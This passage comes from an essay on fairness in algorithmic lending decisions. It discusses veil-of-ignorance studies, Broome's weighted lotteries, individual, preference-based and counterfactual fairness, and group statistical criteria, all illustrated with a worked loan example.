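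The lending example shows how this happens. Heidari and colleagues assigned a benefit of 0 to a wrongly unfavourable decision, 1 to a correct decision and 1.5 to a wrongly favourable one. With these values and α equal to 1, the original lender, which refuses everyone at 0.2, scores 0.95. If it approved all 600 applicants, it would score 1.25, even though half of them would default. A loan that someone cannot repay may not benefit the borrower, so lending needs different values. This veil of ignorance also leaves out the savers whose money the bank lends, because the person behind it can only turn out to be an applicant.

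Economists have asked whether someone behind a veil of ignorance would ever choose the statistical tests that most researchers on algorithmic fairness use, such as equal error rates. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) conclude that the two approaches are fundamentally different. For example, refusing all 600 applicants would make the approval rates equal, but hardly anyone who might be one of the applicants would choose it.

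Whether people behind a veil side with Harsanyi or Rawls is partly an empirical question. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or of helping the most disadvantaged players. Only some participants knew their own field when they chose.

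In four of the five studies, the people who didn't know their field were more likely to help the worst off. In the first study, the odds of that choice were 9.3 times higher behind the veil, but there were only 239 participants and the confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The two largest studies, with about 890 people each, provide better estimates of 2.6 and 2.2. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only bar charts of the results, and found no significant effect. They suggest that people need the principles in words before they reason morally about them.

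The researchers also offered participants a hypothetical second round in a different field. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to the principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others kept to their choice, so the veil strengthened commitment only to helping the worst off. This partly supports Rawls, who expected people to keep endorsing what they chose behind the veil after it was lifted.

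The reasons for their choices are less certain. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But they gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. In the fourth study, the veil still made participants more likely to help the worst off, even though they knew the other players were bots. Since nobody needs to be fair to a bot, some participants may have been protecting themselves in case they got a sparse field.

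Still, most people behind the veil gave up the largest total harvest, even though it also offered the largest average bonus to someone who didn't know her field. Harsanyi's rule predicted their behaviour badly, but that doesn't make it the wrong rule. The participants all lived in the United Kingdom and had only two principles to choose from. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people had supported a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. That compromise would select the 80 and 30 policy if the minimum were 30, and the 60 and 40 policy if it were 40.

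### Claims and lotteries

The veil of ignorance doesn't help much in deciding how to choose among the 300 applicants who score 0.8. Someone who didn't know which of them she was would have a 50% chance of a loan whether the lender drew lots or went in alphabetical order. The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem for Harsanyi's theory in 1967. If two people would benefit equally from something only one can have, giving it to one of them produces the same expected utility as tossing a coin, yet most people think the coin toss is fairer.

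The philosopher John Broome has a theory that explains why. Fairness, for Broome, concerns only claims, and it requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, among other things. Not every need creates one. The philosopher Christian Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of a cook who needs an onion. She may have a claim on a neighbour whom she has helped in the past, but very few other people owe her an onion. A bank does not owe a loan to everyone who needs one either, though it arguably owes something to people who apply on the terms it has advertised and meet them. Claims are easier to find when a public agency distributes medical care or benefits. The theory has also attracted philosophers who want a principled way to choose among statistical measures of fairness, including Castro, in *Broomean(ish)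 Algorithmic Fairness?*

Fairness in this sense is entirely comparative. If 300 people have equal claims and the lender refuses them all, it has treated them perfectly fairly. Broome accepts this because he thinks claims also create a separate requirement to satisfy them, which is not part of fairness. A doctor who can save one patient or two others, but not all three, should not let everyone die for the sake of equal treatment, because the benefit of saving some outweighs the unfairness.

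A lottery is a compromise between these requirements, because it gives people with equal claims an equal chance but unequal results. Drawing lots among the 300 applicants would give each a 50 percent chance, and on average 100 of the loans would go to A and 50 to B. Piller notes that when the benefit is small, it may be better for nobody to have it. Children who disagree about a family outing may prefer staying at home to watching a sibling win the draw, and Broome's theory gives some support to that preference.

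When claims differ in strength, Broome proposes a weighted lottery. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, states the rule as a formula. If n people have claims of strength s₁ to sₙ on one indivisible good, then

chance of person i = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + sₙ).

Two people whose claims are in a ratio of 3 to 1 therefore have chances of 75 percent and 25 percent of receiving the good. If the good is divisible, they receive those fractions of it instead. Money is usually divisible, but Sharadin observes that this depends on what it is for. A loan that covers three quarters of a student's tuition may be no more use to her than no loan, and the lender should then treat it as indivisible.

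The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more, Broome's rule seems to give the man roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine while the woman dies. Hooker thinks it is completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't support a lottery here. Ignoring the man's weak claim is slightly unfair, but a lottery risks ignoring the woman's strong one, which would be much worse. A lottery makes more sense when the claims are close in strength. If two colleagues finish a job early and only one can go home, it seems harsh to give no chance to the one who did slightly less of the work.

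James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can work out how much weight each claim should get. They add a third patient, who needs the medicine to save an arm. His claim is stronger than that of the man who needs it to save a finger, but they see no accurate way to calculate how much stronger. Since fairness cannot require the impossible, they conclude that it doesn't require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

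Sharadin answers that the formula needs only the ratio between claims. If two patients will both die without the medicine, each should have a half chance, whatever number one assigns to a life. The objection would also apply to dividing grain or money fairly among people with unequal claims, which requires the same comparison and which Kirkpatrick and Eastwood did not set out to attack. Sharadin treats the ability to measure claims as a background condition for acting fairly. If people can't meet it, they should look for rules of thumb that come close, just as someone who doesn't know exactly how confident she is can still try to follow the laws of probability.

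This seems right as a defence of the theory, but in practice a lender that wants weights for a lottery will be tempted to use the scores it already has, whether or not they measure what it owes each applicant.

### Applicants just below the threshold

Suppose a richer model gives one applicant a score of 0.76 and another 0.74. With a threshold of 0.75, the first certainly gets a loan and the second certainly doesn't. If their scores measured the strength of their claims and only one loan were available, Broome's formula would give them chances of 50.7 and 49.3 percent.

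Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, uses Broome's theory to argue that thresholds are sometimes unfair and that lotteries would be fairer. In a talk at Oxford, *Justification, Decision Thresholds, and Randomness*, she observed that researchers on fair machine learning usually take equal treatment to require a single threshold for everyone and some kind of equality in error rates. Critics have mostly attacked the error-rate requirement, but Vredenburgh attacks the single threshold, which most people would regard as fair.

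One objection is that lotteries are only for breaking ties, so the applicant at 0.76 should get the loan. Vredenburgh's reply concerns criteria that are both arbitrary and highly standardised. The difference between 0.74 and 0.76 is unimportant, but if many lenders use the same model and cut-off, they all reject the applicant at 0.74. Creel and Hellman worry about this kind of exclusion in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. If each lender ran its own lottery, the applicant would have a new chance at each one.

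Vredenburgh also rejects the objection that a lottery is no better than any other arbitrary method, such as taking applicants in alphabetical order. One reason to agree with her is that a lender using a lottery could truthfully tell each losing applicant that the same procedure might easily have chosen them. Under alphabetical order, an applicant named Zimmerman would always lose to one named Adams.

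*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) notes that lotteries have already been used to allocate places at public schools and medical schools, and treatments for COVID-19. It applies Broome's idea to machine learning and recommends randomising when claims are uncertain as well as when they are known. The version that MIT News describes would use little randomness when the model's prediction is confident and more when it is uncertain, so that the same mistake doesn't keep excluding the same people.

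*Fair by chance?* goes further. For costly treatments that work for relatively few patients, such as immunotherapy, it proposes that each patient's chance of treatment should match her estimated probability of responding to it. The article acknowledges that the treatment may then not go to the patients most likely to benefit.

A weighted lottery would be expensive for the lender. Suppose the lender entered all 600 applicants in a draw for its 150 loans, with weights of 4 to 1 to match scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Applicants scoring 0.8 would each have a 40 percent chance of a loan and those scoring 0.2 a 10 percent chance, so on average 120 loans would go to the first group and 30 to the second. About 48 borrowers would default. If a repaid loan earns G and a default costs 3G, the lender would lose 42G. If it drew lots among only the 300 applicants scoring 0.8, about 30 borrowers would default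 and it would make a profit of 30G.

It is also doubtful whether fairness requires the wider draw. A patient's chance of recovering may well strengthen her claim to treatment, because recovery would benefit her, whereas an applicant's chance of repaying is mainly a reason why lending to her would be profitable. Someone at 0.2 may need the money more than anyone at 0.8, and a lottery weighted by scores would not account for that. Vredenburgh's argument is much more convincing for the applicants at 0.74 and 0.76, because the model may have ranked them in the wrong order and the lender would lose very little by choosing between them at random.

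### Respect and reasons

An applicant who loses a correctly weighted lottery may still feel badly treated if nobody will tell her how it worked. The philosophers Benedetta Giovanola and Simona Tiribelli argue that work on algorithms has paid too little attention to such complaints. In their view, fairness concerns how people relate to each other as well as how goods are distributed. It has three components: fair equality of opportunity, an equal right to justification, and fair equality of relationship. They base all three on respect for people, both as persons like any other and as particular individuals.

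Earnest's staff allegedly picked false reasons for refusals from a drop-down menu. This would have violated applicants' right to justification even if every refusal was correct, because they could not challenge the real grounds or do anything about them. Lenders find it harder to respect applicants as particular individuals, because a hundred people in A have the same score of 0.2, whatever the differences between them.

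*Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* (Schultz, 2026) draws a more radical conclusion from Rawls. Rawls held that citizens should regard each other as free, meaning able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and as sources of valid claims in their own right. Schultz argues that an algorithm cannot regard anyone this way because it doesn't think, and that treating people as predictable is incompatible with treating them as free. If a court denies bail because a model gives a defendant a 75 percent chance of fleeing, Schultz asks in what sense the court has treated the defendant as free.

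As it stands, this argument would also count against predictions made without algorithms. Judges predicted whether defendants would flee long before they had software, and confidently predicting that a friend will keep a promise doesn't deny her freedom to break it. A lender can also use a prediction in a way that respects an applicant's ability to change, for example by telling her which debt to pay off before she applies again.

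Schultz is more persuasive about justification. He thinks that having a human official make the final decision answers his argument only if the official has reasons beyond the model's output. Otherwise the official's presence is "merely performative". If a judge cites two missed court dates, the defendant can respond, perhaps by explaining that he was in hospital on both days, but if she can only repeat the model's figure of 75 percent, he can dispute only the calculation.

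## Criteria that compare one person with another

A judge who can only repeat a model's figure cannot give a defendant reasons, but an outsider can still check how the model treats the defendant compared with other people. Computer scientists have defined several criteria for such checks, and three of them resemble role reversal. Individual fairness compares an applicant with similar people. Preference-based fairness compares what her group gets with what it would get under another group's rule. Counterfactual fairness compares her with the person she would have been in another group.

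### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the maxim of treating like cases alike into an inequality. They describe a decision procedure M as giving each person a probability of each outcome, so M(x) might be a 70 percent chance of approval for applicant x. The procedure is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

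D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the distance between the two people. It is near 0 if they are alike for the purpose at hand and near 1 if they are very different. D is the distance between the decisions made about them. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can be the difference between their chances of approval.

To use the inequality, someone has to define d. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) does this for job applicants by taking the differences in their education and experience, dividing each by the largest difference in the data, and averaging the results. A lender could do the same with income and length of credit history. Suppose one applicant earns $40,000 and has a six-year history, while another earns $50,000 and has a nine-year history. If the largest differences in the lender's data are $100,000 and 30 years, both results are 0.1, and so is their average.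 The applicants' chances of approval may then differ by at most 10 percentage points, so chances of 70 and 90 percent would violate the inequality.

Now suppose the lender adds the default rate at each applicant's college to the metric, as Earnest allegedly did to one of its models, and the two colleges differ by 0.7 on this scale. The average rises to 0.3, so the same 20-point gap becomes acceptable, even though the applicants and their chances of approval have not changed.

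A sharp threshold breaks the rule under almost any sensible metric. If d is the difference between two applicants' scores, the applicants at 0.76 and 0.74 are 0.02 apart, but a cut-off at 0.75 guarantees the first a loan and the second a rejection. To comply, the lender would have to make the chance of approval rise gradually around the cut-off. Vredenburgh also recommends using chance near thresholds, but she bases her argument on the strength of people's claims.

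The rule can also hurt good borrowers. Under the same metric, the lender's 300 applicants at 0.8 are 0.6 away from the 300 at 0.2. If it approves everyone at 0.8, it must approve 40 percent of those at 0.2, and it loses 204G overall. Its most profitable option is to approve a random 60 percent of the applicants at 0.8 and nobody at 0.2, which reduces its profit from 60G under its original rule to 36G. That turns away 120 people at 0.8, of whom 96 would have repaid, and helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. The lender could avoid it by rescaling the metric so that 0.8 and 0.2 are a distance of 1 apart, which would allow its original rule again.

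This lender would approve 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Dwork and colleagues proved that the distance between two groups limits how far their approval rates can differ. They measure this distance as the least movement needed to make one group's distribution match the other's. Here a third of A would have to move from 0.8 to 0.2, a distance of 0.6, so the limit is one third of 0.6, or 20 percentage points. Individual fairness therefore guarantees similar approval rates only for groups that are similar under the metric.

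Some obviously bad rules satisfy the criterion. A lender could refuse all 600 applicants, for example, because everyone would have the same chance of approval. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the criterion compares only people who are similar. Once applicants at 0.8 and 0.2 are a distance of 1 apart, the inequality doesn't limit how differently the lender treats them or determine who should do better, so a lender that approved everyone at 0.2 and refused everyone at 0.8 would also satisfy it.

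### Who decides which people are alike

Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than trusting the company making the decisions to choose it. They want the metric to be public and open to revision. Ideally it would capture who is truly similar, but they accept that in practice it will be society's best approximation.

Lenders already have a rough metric for comparing applicants, the credit score. Using it is convenient but risky, because a lender that measures similarity with its own score will never discover that the score is unfair. If the score penalises people for where they went to college, they will count as different from otherwise identical applicants, and the lender may treat them differently.

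Another of their suggestions shows how much moral argument the metric can hide. If one group has had less access to good schools, its test results may understate its members' potential. Someone could then adjust the metric to treat the strongest members of each group as similar. A person who opposes affirmative action would reject this adjustment, and the mathematical inequality can't settle the disagreement.

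Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, observed that the need for a metric had kept the criterion out of practical use. She proposed approximating one by asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions. The arbiter must know the field and be free of explicit bias, and these assumptions set aside much of the difficulty. According to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), even experts may be unable to judge how similar two people are, let alone write down a precise formula. It proposes asking them only which people are equally deserving, and pooling the answers of many judges to reduce noise.

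In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to derive a metric from people's ratings. They asked 20 Americans who had served on juries how likely each of 200 defendants was to commit another crime within two years. They then used algorithms to search for a distance that put defendants with similar ratings close together. On new cases, the learned distances predicted which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's much better than a plain distance between the defendants' features did. The advantage shrank to between two and five percentage points when the researchers used COMPAS's own scores instead of the jurors' ratings, and the learned distance still got roughly 30% or more of the comparisons wrong.

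A deeper problem is that the jurors rated risk. A metric built from their answers shows which defendants look equally dangerous, but people may think that two equally dangerous defendants deserve different treatment. The jurors disagreed about how to treat defendants at a given level of risk. On average, they would have granted bail to 19 percent of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one juror would have released 76.5 percent of such defendants and others none.

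*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each and asked whether a model should treat the two in each pair equally. The researchers then trained a separate model for each student and set how closely it had to follow that student's answers. Meeting some students' demands for equal treatment reduced accuracy very little. Other students' demands conflicted so much with accurate prediction that they could be met only by mixing in random guesses. The number of demands explained only part of this difference. Among students who made about 16 each, the models' error rates still differed by nearly eight percentage points. For comparison, the best model in the study was wrong 32 percent of the time. None of the students would be judged by the model, and the researchers warn against basing policy on the students' answers.

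Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asks separately which people are similar and how far their scores may differ. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of White defendants without seeing their race. Agreement on the two sets was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Another 60 people, half of them Black and half White, then judged whether particular gaps in risk scores were acceptable between similar defendants. The median tolerance was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among White respondents. With 30 people in each group, this is too little evidence to show that the two populations differ.

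A model trained to respect these tolerances violated them for 3 percent of pairs, compared with 22 percent for a model trained on a looser standard, and its accuracy fell only from 68.1 to 67.2 percent. But Shah also found that shrinking every score to a tenth of its distance from 0.5 removed all the observed violations without changing any defendant's decision at a threshold of 0.5. A lender could likewise turn its scores of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.53 and 0.47 and still approve and refuse the same people. The shrunken scores are also worse as probabilities, because 80 percent of the people at 0.53 would repay. Dwork and colleagues' version prevents this workaround because it limits the gap between decisions.

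A regulator trying to satisfy two communities that disagree about who is similar may have to change scores much more than either community's standard requires alone. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard treats the first two people as similar to each other, and likewise the last two, and allows a gap of at most 1/6 within each pair. Satisfying it requires moving each score by 1/12. Another standard allows the same gap between the second and third people, and requires moving their scores by 1/12. Satisfying both standards links all four people in a chain, so the first and last can be at most 3/6 apart, and each of their scores has to move by 1/4, three times the movement that either standard requires alone.

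Giving each community its own standard is also unsafe. Shah points out that a model could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without breaking a rule that compares people only within communities.

Even a metric that everyone accepted would be hard to enforce. The 600 applicants form 179,700 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) explains that a developer who sees the distances for only a sample of pairs cannot guarantee fairness for all of them, because the metric may depend on information missing from the data and look arbitrarily complicated to the developer.

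### Rules that each group prefers

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, avoid the question of who is similar by borrowing an idea from economics. A division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Applied to groups, this gives a criterion that they call preferred treatment. If the lender uses rule θ_A for group A and rule θ_B for group B, and B_A(θ) is the share of group A that rule θ would approve, then the lender must ensure that

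B_A(θ_A) ≥ B_A(θ_B) and B_B(θ_B) ≥ B_B(θ_A).

Suppose the length of an applicant's credit history predicts repayment well in A, but a record of paying rent on time predicts it better in B, where many people have never borrowed from a bank. The lender writes a separate rule for each group. A's rule approves 200 of the 300 people in A, while B's rule would approve only 120 of them. B's rule approves 100 people in B, while A's rule would approve only 50. The lender treats the groups differently and approves twice as many people in A, but neither group would get more approvals under the other's rule. Using one rule for everybody could be worse for one group or both. In an example by Zafar and colleagues, where different features are informative about men and women, the most accurate single rule rejects every man.

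Preferred treatment rules out the crudest discrimination. When American lenders required married women, but not married men, to get a spouse's signature, the women would have preferred the men's rule. The criterion also rules out a simple form of affirmative action. If the lender lowered B's threshold to 0.1 and left A's at 0.75, all 300 people in A would qualify under B's rule but only 200 under their own, so A would prefer B's rule. Zafar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a system that passes could not be accused of reverse discrimination. People who think B is owed compensation for past treatment will see it as a defect.

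Any lender that uses the same rule for everyone also meets the criterion, however badly the rule suits one group, because applicants have no other rule to envy. For example, a single model that penalised applicants for their college's default rate would pass.

Zafar and colleagues' second criterion, preferred impact, requires each group to do at least as well as it would under a lender that approves the same share of every group. In the running example, the most profitable way to equalise the shares is to approve 100 people in each group, which means refusing 100 people in A who score 0.8. The original lender approves 200 in A and 100 in B, so it passes, because A is better off and B is no worse off. It also earns 60G instead of 40G. But a lender could also equalise the shares by approving 200 in each group, and the original lender fails against that baseline because it gives B 100 fewer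 loans. The result depends on which equal-shares lender is the baseline, and using the most profitable one favours the original lender.

Zafar and colleagues tested both criteria on 20,000 artificial cases. Separate rules for each group, with no fairness requirement, were right 87 percent of the time and gave favourable decisions to 16 percent of one group and 85 percent of the other. A model that equalised these shares was right only 57 percent of the time. Preferred treatment restored accuracy to 87 percent, but the shares remained far apart, at 20 and 84 percent. Preferred impact reached 76 percent accuracy and gave both groups more favourable decisions than equal shares did. On real records of defendants, incomes and police stops, either criterion alone reduced accuracy less than equal shares did, though imposing both at once did slightly worse than equal shares on the income data.

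Many people will consider a gap of 20 to 84 percent unfair, whether or not either group would prefer the other's rules. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares may sometimes be the better goal.

Their two criteria are unusual in referring to what people want. In *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) sorted the formal definitions they surveyed into those that demand equality and those that satisfy preferences, and only these two were in the second group. In this respect the two criteria are closer to the Golden Rule than individual fairness, which relies on somebody's judgment of who is alike, or counterfactual fairness, which relies on a theory of causes. A system could satisfy either of those even if everyone affected would prefer a different system.

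In practice, Zafar and colleagues assume, without asking the groups, that each one prefers the rule that gives it favourable decisions most often. They acknowledge that some members may disagree. For example, someone in A with a short credit history and perfect rent payments would rather face B's rule. The assumption is also doubtful for loans, since four in five people who score 0.2 would default. Zafar and colleagues mention an alternative that would help here, which is to count favourable decisions only among people with the good outcome, in this case those who would repay.

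Ferrara defends a much stricter idea of equal treatment, in which how a model reaches its scores must not depend on group membership, even indirectly. The test uses Shapley values, which measure how much each feature raised or lowered a person's score. A second program predicts people's groups from these values alone, and the model fails if the predictions are better than chance. The test can detect a model that penalises a group on one feature and favours it on another, so that overall approval rates look equal.

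A lender with separate rules for groups A and B would very probably fail Ferrara's test even if both groups preferred the arrangement, and so would the original lender with its single rule. A person's Shapley values add up to the difference between her score and the average, so they reveal her score. Guessing group A for everyone who scored 0.8 and group B for everyone who scored 0.2 would be right for 400 of the 600 applicants. The test is therefore useful for finding differences that deserve an explanation, but it is too severe as a definition of unfair treatment, since a lender would fail it merely for applying one rule to groups whose finances differ.

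### The same person in another group

A refused applicant in B may suspect that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to A. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) made this suspicion into a criterion. To apply it, we imagine the same applicant in the other group and change everything that her group has caused. In the loan officer's role reversal, he instead imagines himself in her place and leaves her group, income and debts unchanged.

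Checking the criterion requires a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A simple one for the lender might be

group → credit file ← reliability → repayment

credit file → decision.

Reliability is a background factor that the lender cannot observe. Suppose it has the same distribution in groups A and B. An applicant's credit score equals her reliability if she is in A, but is 10 points lower if she is in B, because the lenders who served B often failed to report payments made on time. The lender approves anyone with at least 60 points, and an applicant in B has 55.

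The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Abduction means inferring the background factors from what is known. Her file of 55 points in group B implies a reliability of 65. Action means changing the protected attribute, so her group becomes A while her reliability stays at 65. Prediction means recomputing everything that follows from the change. Her file now has 65 points and the lender approves her, so the original refusal was counterfactually unfair.

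Real data rarely reveal a background factor so exactly, so the formal definition uses probabilities. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other features, U the background factors and Ŷ the decision. A procedure is counterfactually fair if, for every decision y and every other group a′,

Counterfactual fairness compares a person's prediction with the one they would have received if a protected attribute, such as race or sex, had been different. For a person with features X = x and protected attribute A = a, the prediction Ŷ must have the same probability of taking any value y whether A is set to a or to another value a′: P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

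In both expressions, the person's actual features and group supply the evidence about U.

Changing only the group recorded on her application would not have revealed the problem, because her file would still show 55 points and the lender would still refuse her. Audits that change only the name on an application have the same limitation.

The lender could satisfy the criterion by adding 10 points to every file from B, which is equivalent to deciding by reliability. It would need to know each applicant's group to do this, so a rule against using the protected attribute would preserve the unfairness. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. People of one race prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else, while aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars. An insurer that looks only at the car's colour overcharges people of that race. If it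 also considers race, it can work out how strongly a red car indicates aggressive driving.

They tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. One counterfactually fair model estimated an unobserved quantity they labelled "knowledge". Another used the difference between each student's actual results and those predicted from the student's race and sex. The typical errors of these two models were 6 and 5 percent larger, respectively, than those of a model that used all the data, including race and sex. A model that left out race and sex was slightly more accurate than both, but its predictions changed when the researchers changed a student's race in their simulation.

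That simulation assumed that the causal graph with "knowledge" in it was correct. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable, because many different sets of equations fit the same data. Whether a lender finds its own decision fair depends on these assumptions. If the lender claimed that the missing 10 points reflected real unreliability in B, it would infer a reliability of 55 for the refused applicant, and the same refusal would count as fair.

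Ferrara describes an audit that needs no causal graph or access to the model's formula. It checks whether people with identical relevant features get different rankings depending on their group. This criterion is much easier to check, but the lender in the example would pass because it treats everyone with 55 points alike. The unfairness in that example is in the credit file, which the audit does not examine for bias.

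The criterion has a stronger consequence when a person's group affects whether she will actually repay. Suppose that B's base rate is 40 percent instead of 60 because employers discriminate against its members. Kusner and colleagues argue that a fair lender should then decide by background factors that discrimination has not affected, rather than try to predict repayment. If those factors have the same distribution in both groups, any rule that uses only them will approve the same share of each. Some researchers have concluded that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, the requirement of equal approval rates.

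*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion. A lender can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. If it approved the 100 most reliable people in A and the 100 least reliable in B, its approval rates would be equal, but 400 of its 600 decisions would change if the applicant's group did. Still, a counterfactually fair lender may approve someone in B who would have repaid in a world without discrimination but will default in this one. Approving her corrects an injustice in her score, but it may leave her with a debt she cannot pay.

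### Whether race and sex can be switched

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that Kusner's second step makes no sense for race or sex. Such causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow is a separate mechanism that someone could in principle change without disturbing the others. An arrow from sex to another variable therefore implies that sex is a trait a person has independently of its usual effects, and that it would remain the same trait without them.

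Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the problem with religion. A causal graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. Modularity implies that all Catholics could switch from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a temple while Catholicism stayed what it is now, with all its other effects intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a conceptual mistake, because such beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, a relation they call constitutive rather than causal. A water molecule is likewise made up of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, which do not cause it the way a thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later. Removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves something other than water.

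Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using a case from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35 percent of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Pearl's graph of the case has one path directly from sex to admission and another through the choice of department, so that an analyst can separate discrimination by the university from the effect of applicants' choices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so an analyst who changes sex while holding the choice of department fixed is also holding part of sex fixed, and has not isolated it.

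In the lender's case, the objection is that growing up in certain neighbourhoods and dealing with certain lenders may be part of what makes someone a member of B. If so, there may be no fact about what this applicant's file would have looked like if she had been in A. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would instead start with a diagram of what makes up the group, and then debate which practices wrongly act on it. Their approach would improve many arguments about discrimination, but they offer the lender no calculation to replace the one they reject.

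Kusner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They regard "race" in a causal graph as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which people can make. For example, changing the name on a job application can change the race that an employer perceives. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has replied similarly to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, arguing that experiments on discrimination usually alter a signal of race, not race itself. They can therefore show that a decision-maker responded to race without anyone having to imagine the applicant as being of another race.

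This defends the experiments well, but counterfactual fairness less well. Changing the signal shows whether the lender reacted to the applicant's group, but it leaves her file at 55 points. Reaching 65 requires working out how belonging to B affected her file before she applied, and the objection is strongest there. The lender may be able to do this without switching anyone's race. In the example, it could ask what her file would contain if her earlier lenders had reported her payments as reliably as other lenders reported those of people in A. That question concerns a specific failure by specific companies, and its answer is also 65. This approach is much harder when the disadvantage began with her parents' schooling or the neighbourhood where she was born.

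## Criteria that compare groups, and why they conflict

Much of the formal work on algorithmic fairness uses criteria built from counts for each group. A lender, for example, knows how many people it approved in groups A and B, and it eventually learns how many of its borrowers repaid. It can use these counts without a similarity metric or a causal graph, even if it can't work out what an applicant's file would have contained in another group. Each criterion sounds reasonable, but a lender usually can't satisfy them all.

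### Five criteria and the complaints they answer

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, Y = 1 means she would repay, S is her score and G is her group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the approval rate among applicants in group A.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

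P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, so it addresses the complaint that people in B get fewer loans, whatever the reason. The lender fails this test because it approves 66.7 percent of applicants in A and 33.3 percent in B. American regulators apply a looser version, the four-fifths rule, to hiring. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers the criterion well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

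Equal opportunity counts only the people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

It answers the complaint of good borrowers in B, whom the lender refuses three times as often as good borrowers in A.

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

The complaint is that the lender approves a larger share of bad risks in A than in B. Unequal false positive rates are more serious in bail cases, where false positives can keep people in jail.

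Predictive parity starts from the people the lender approved and requires the same share of them to repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

This share is the precision, or positive predictive value (PPV). Here it is 80 percent in both groups. If 95 percent of borrowers in B had repaid but only 80 percent of those in A, people in B could suspect that the lender had approved only the safest applicants from their group.

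Calibration within groups applies to scores instead of decisions. For every score s and each group g,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

It answers the complaint that the score understates what people in one group will do. The lender passes at both of its scores.

| Criterion | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 66.7% approved | 33.3% approved | No |
| Equal opportunity | 88.9% of repayers approved | 66.7% of repayers approved | No |
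| Equalized odds | 88.9% of repayers and 33.3% of defaulters approved | 66.7% of repayers and 11.1% of defaulters approved | No |
| Predictive parity | 80% of borrowers repay | 80% of borrowers repay | Yes |
| Calibration within groups | 80% repay at 0.8, 20% at 0.2 | 80% repay at 0.8, 20% at 0.2 | Yes |

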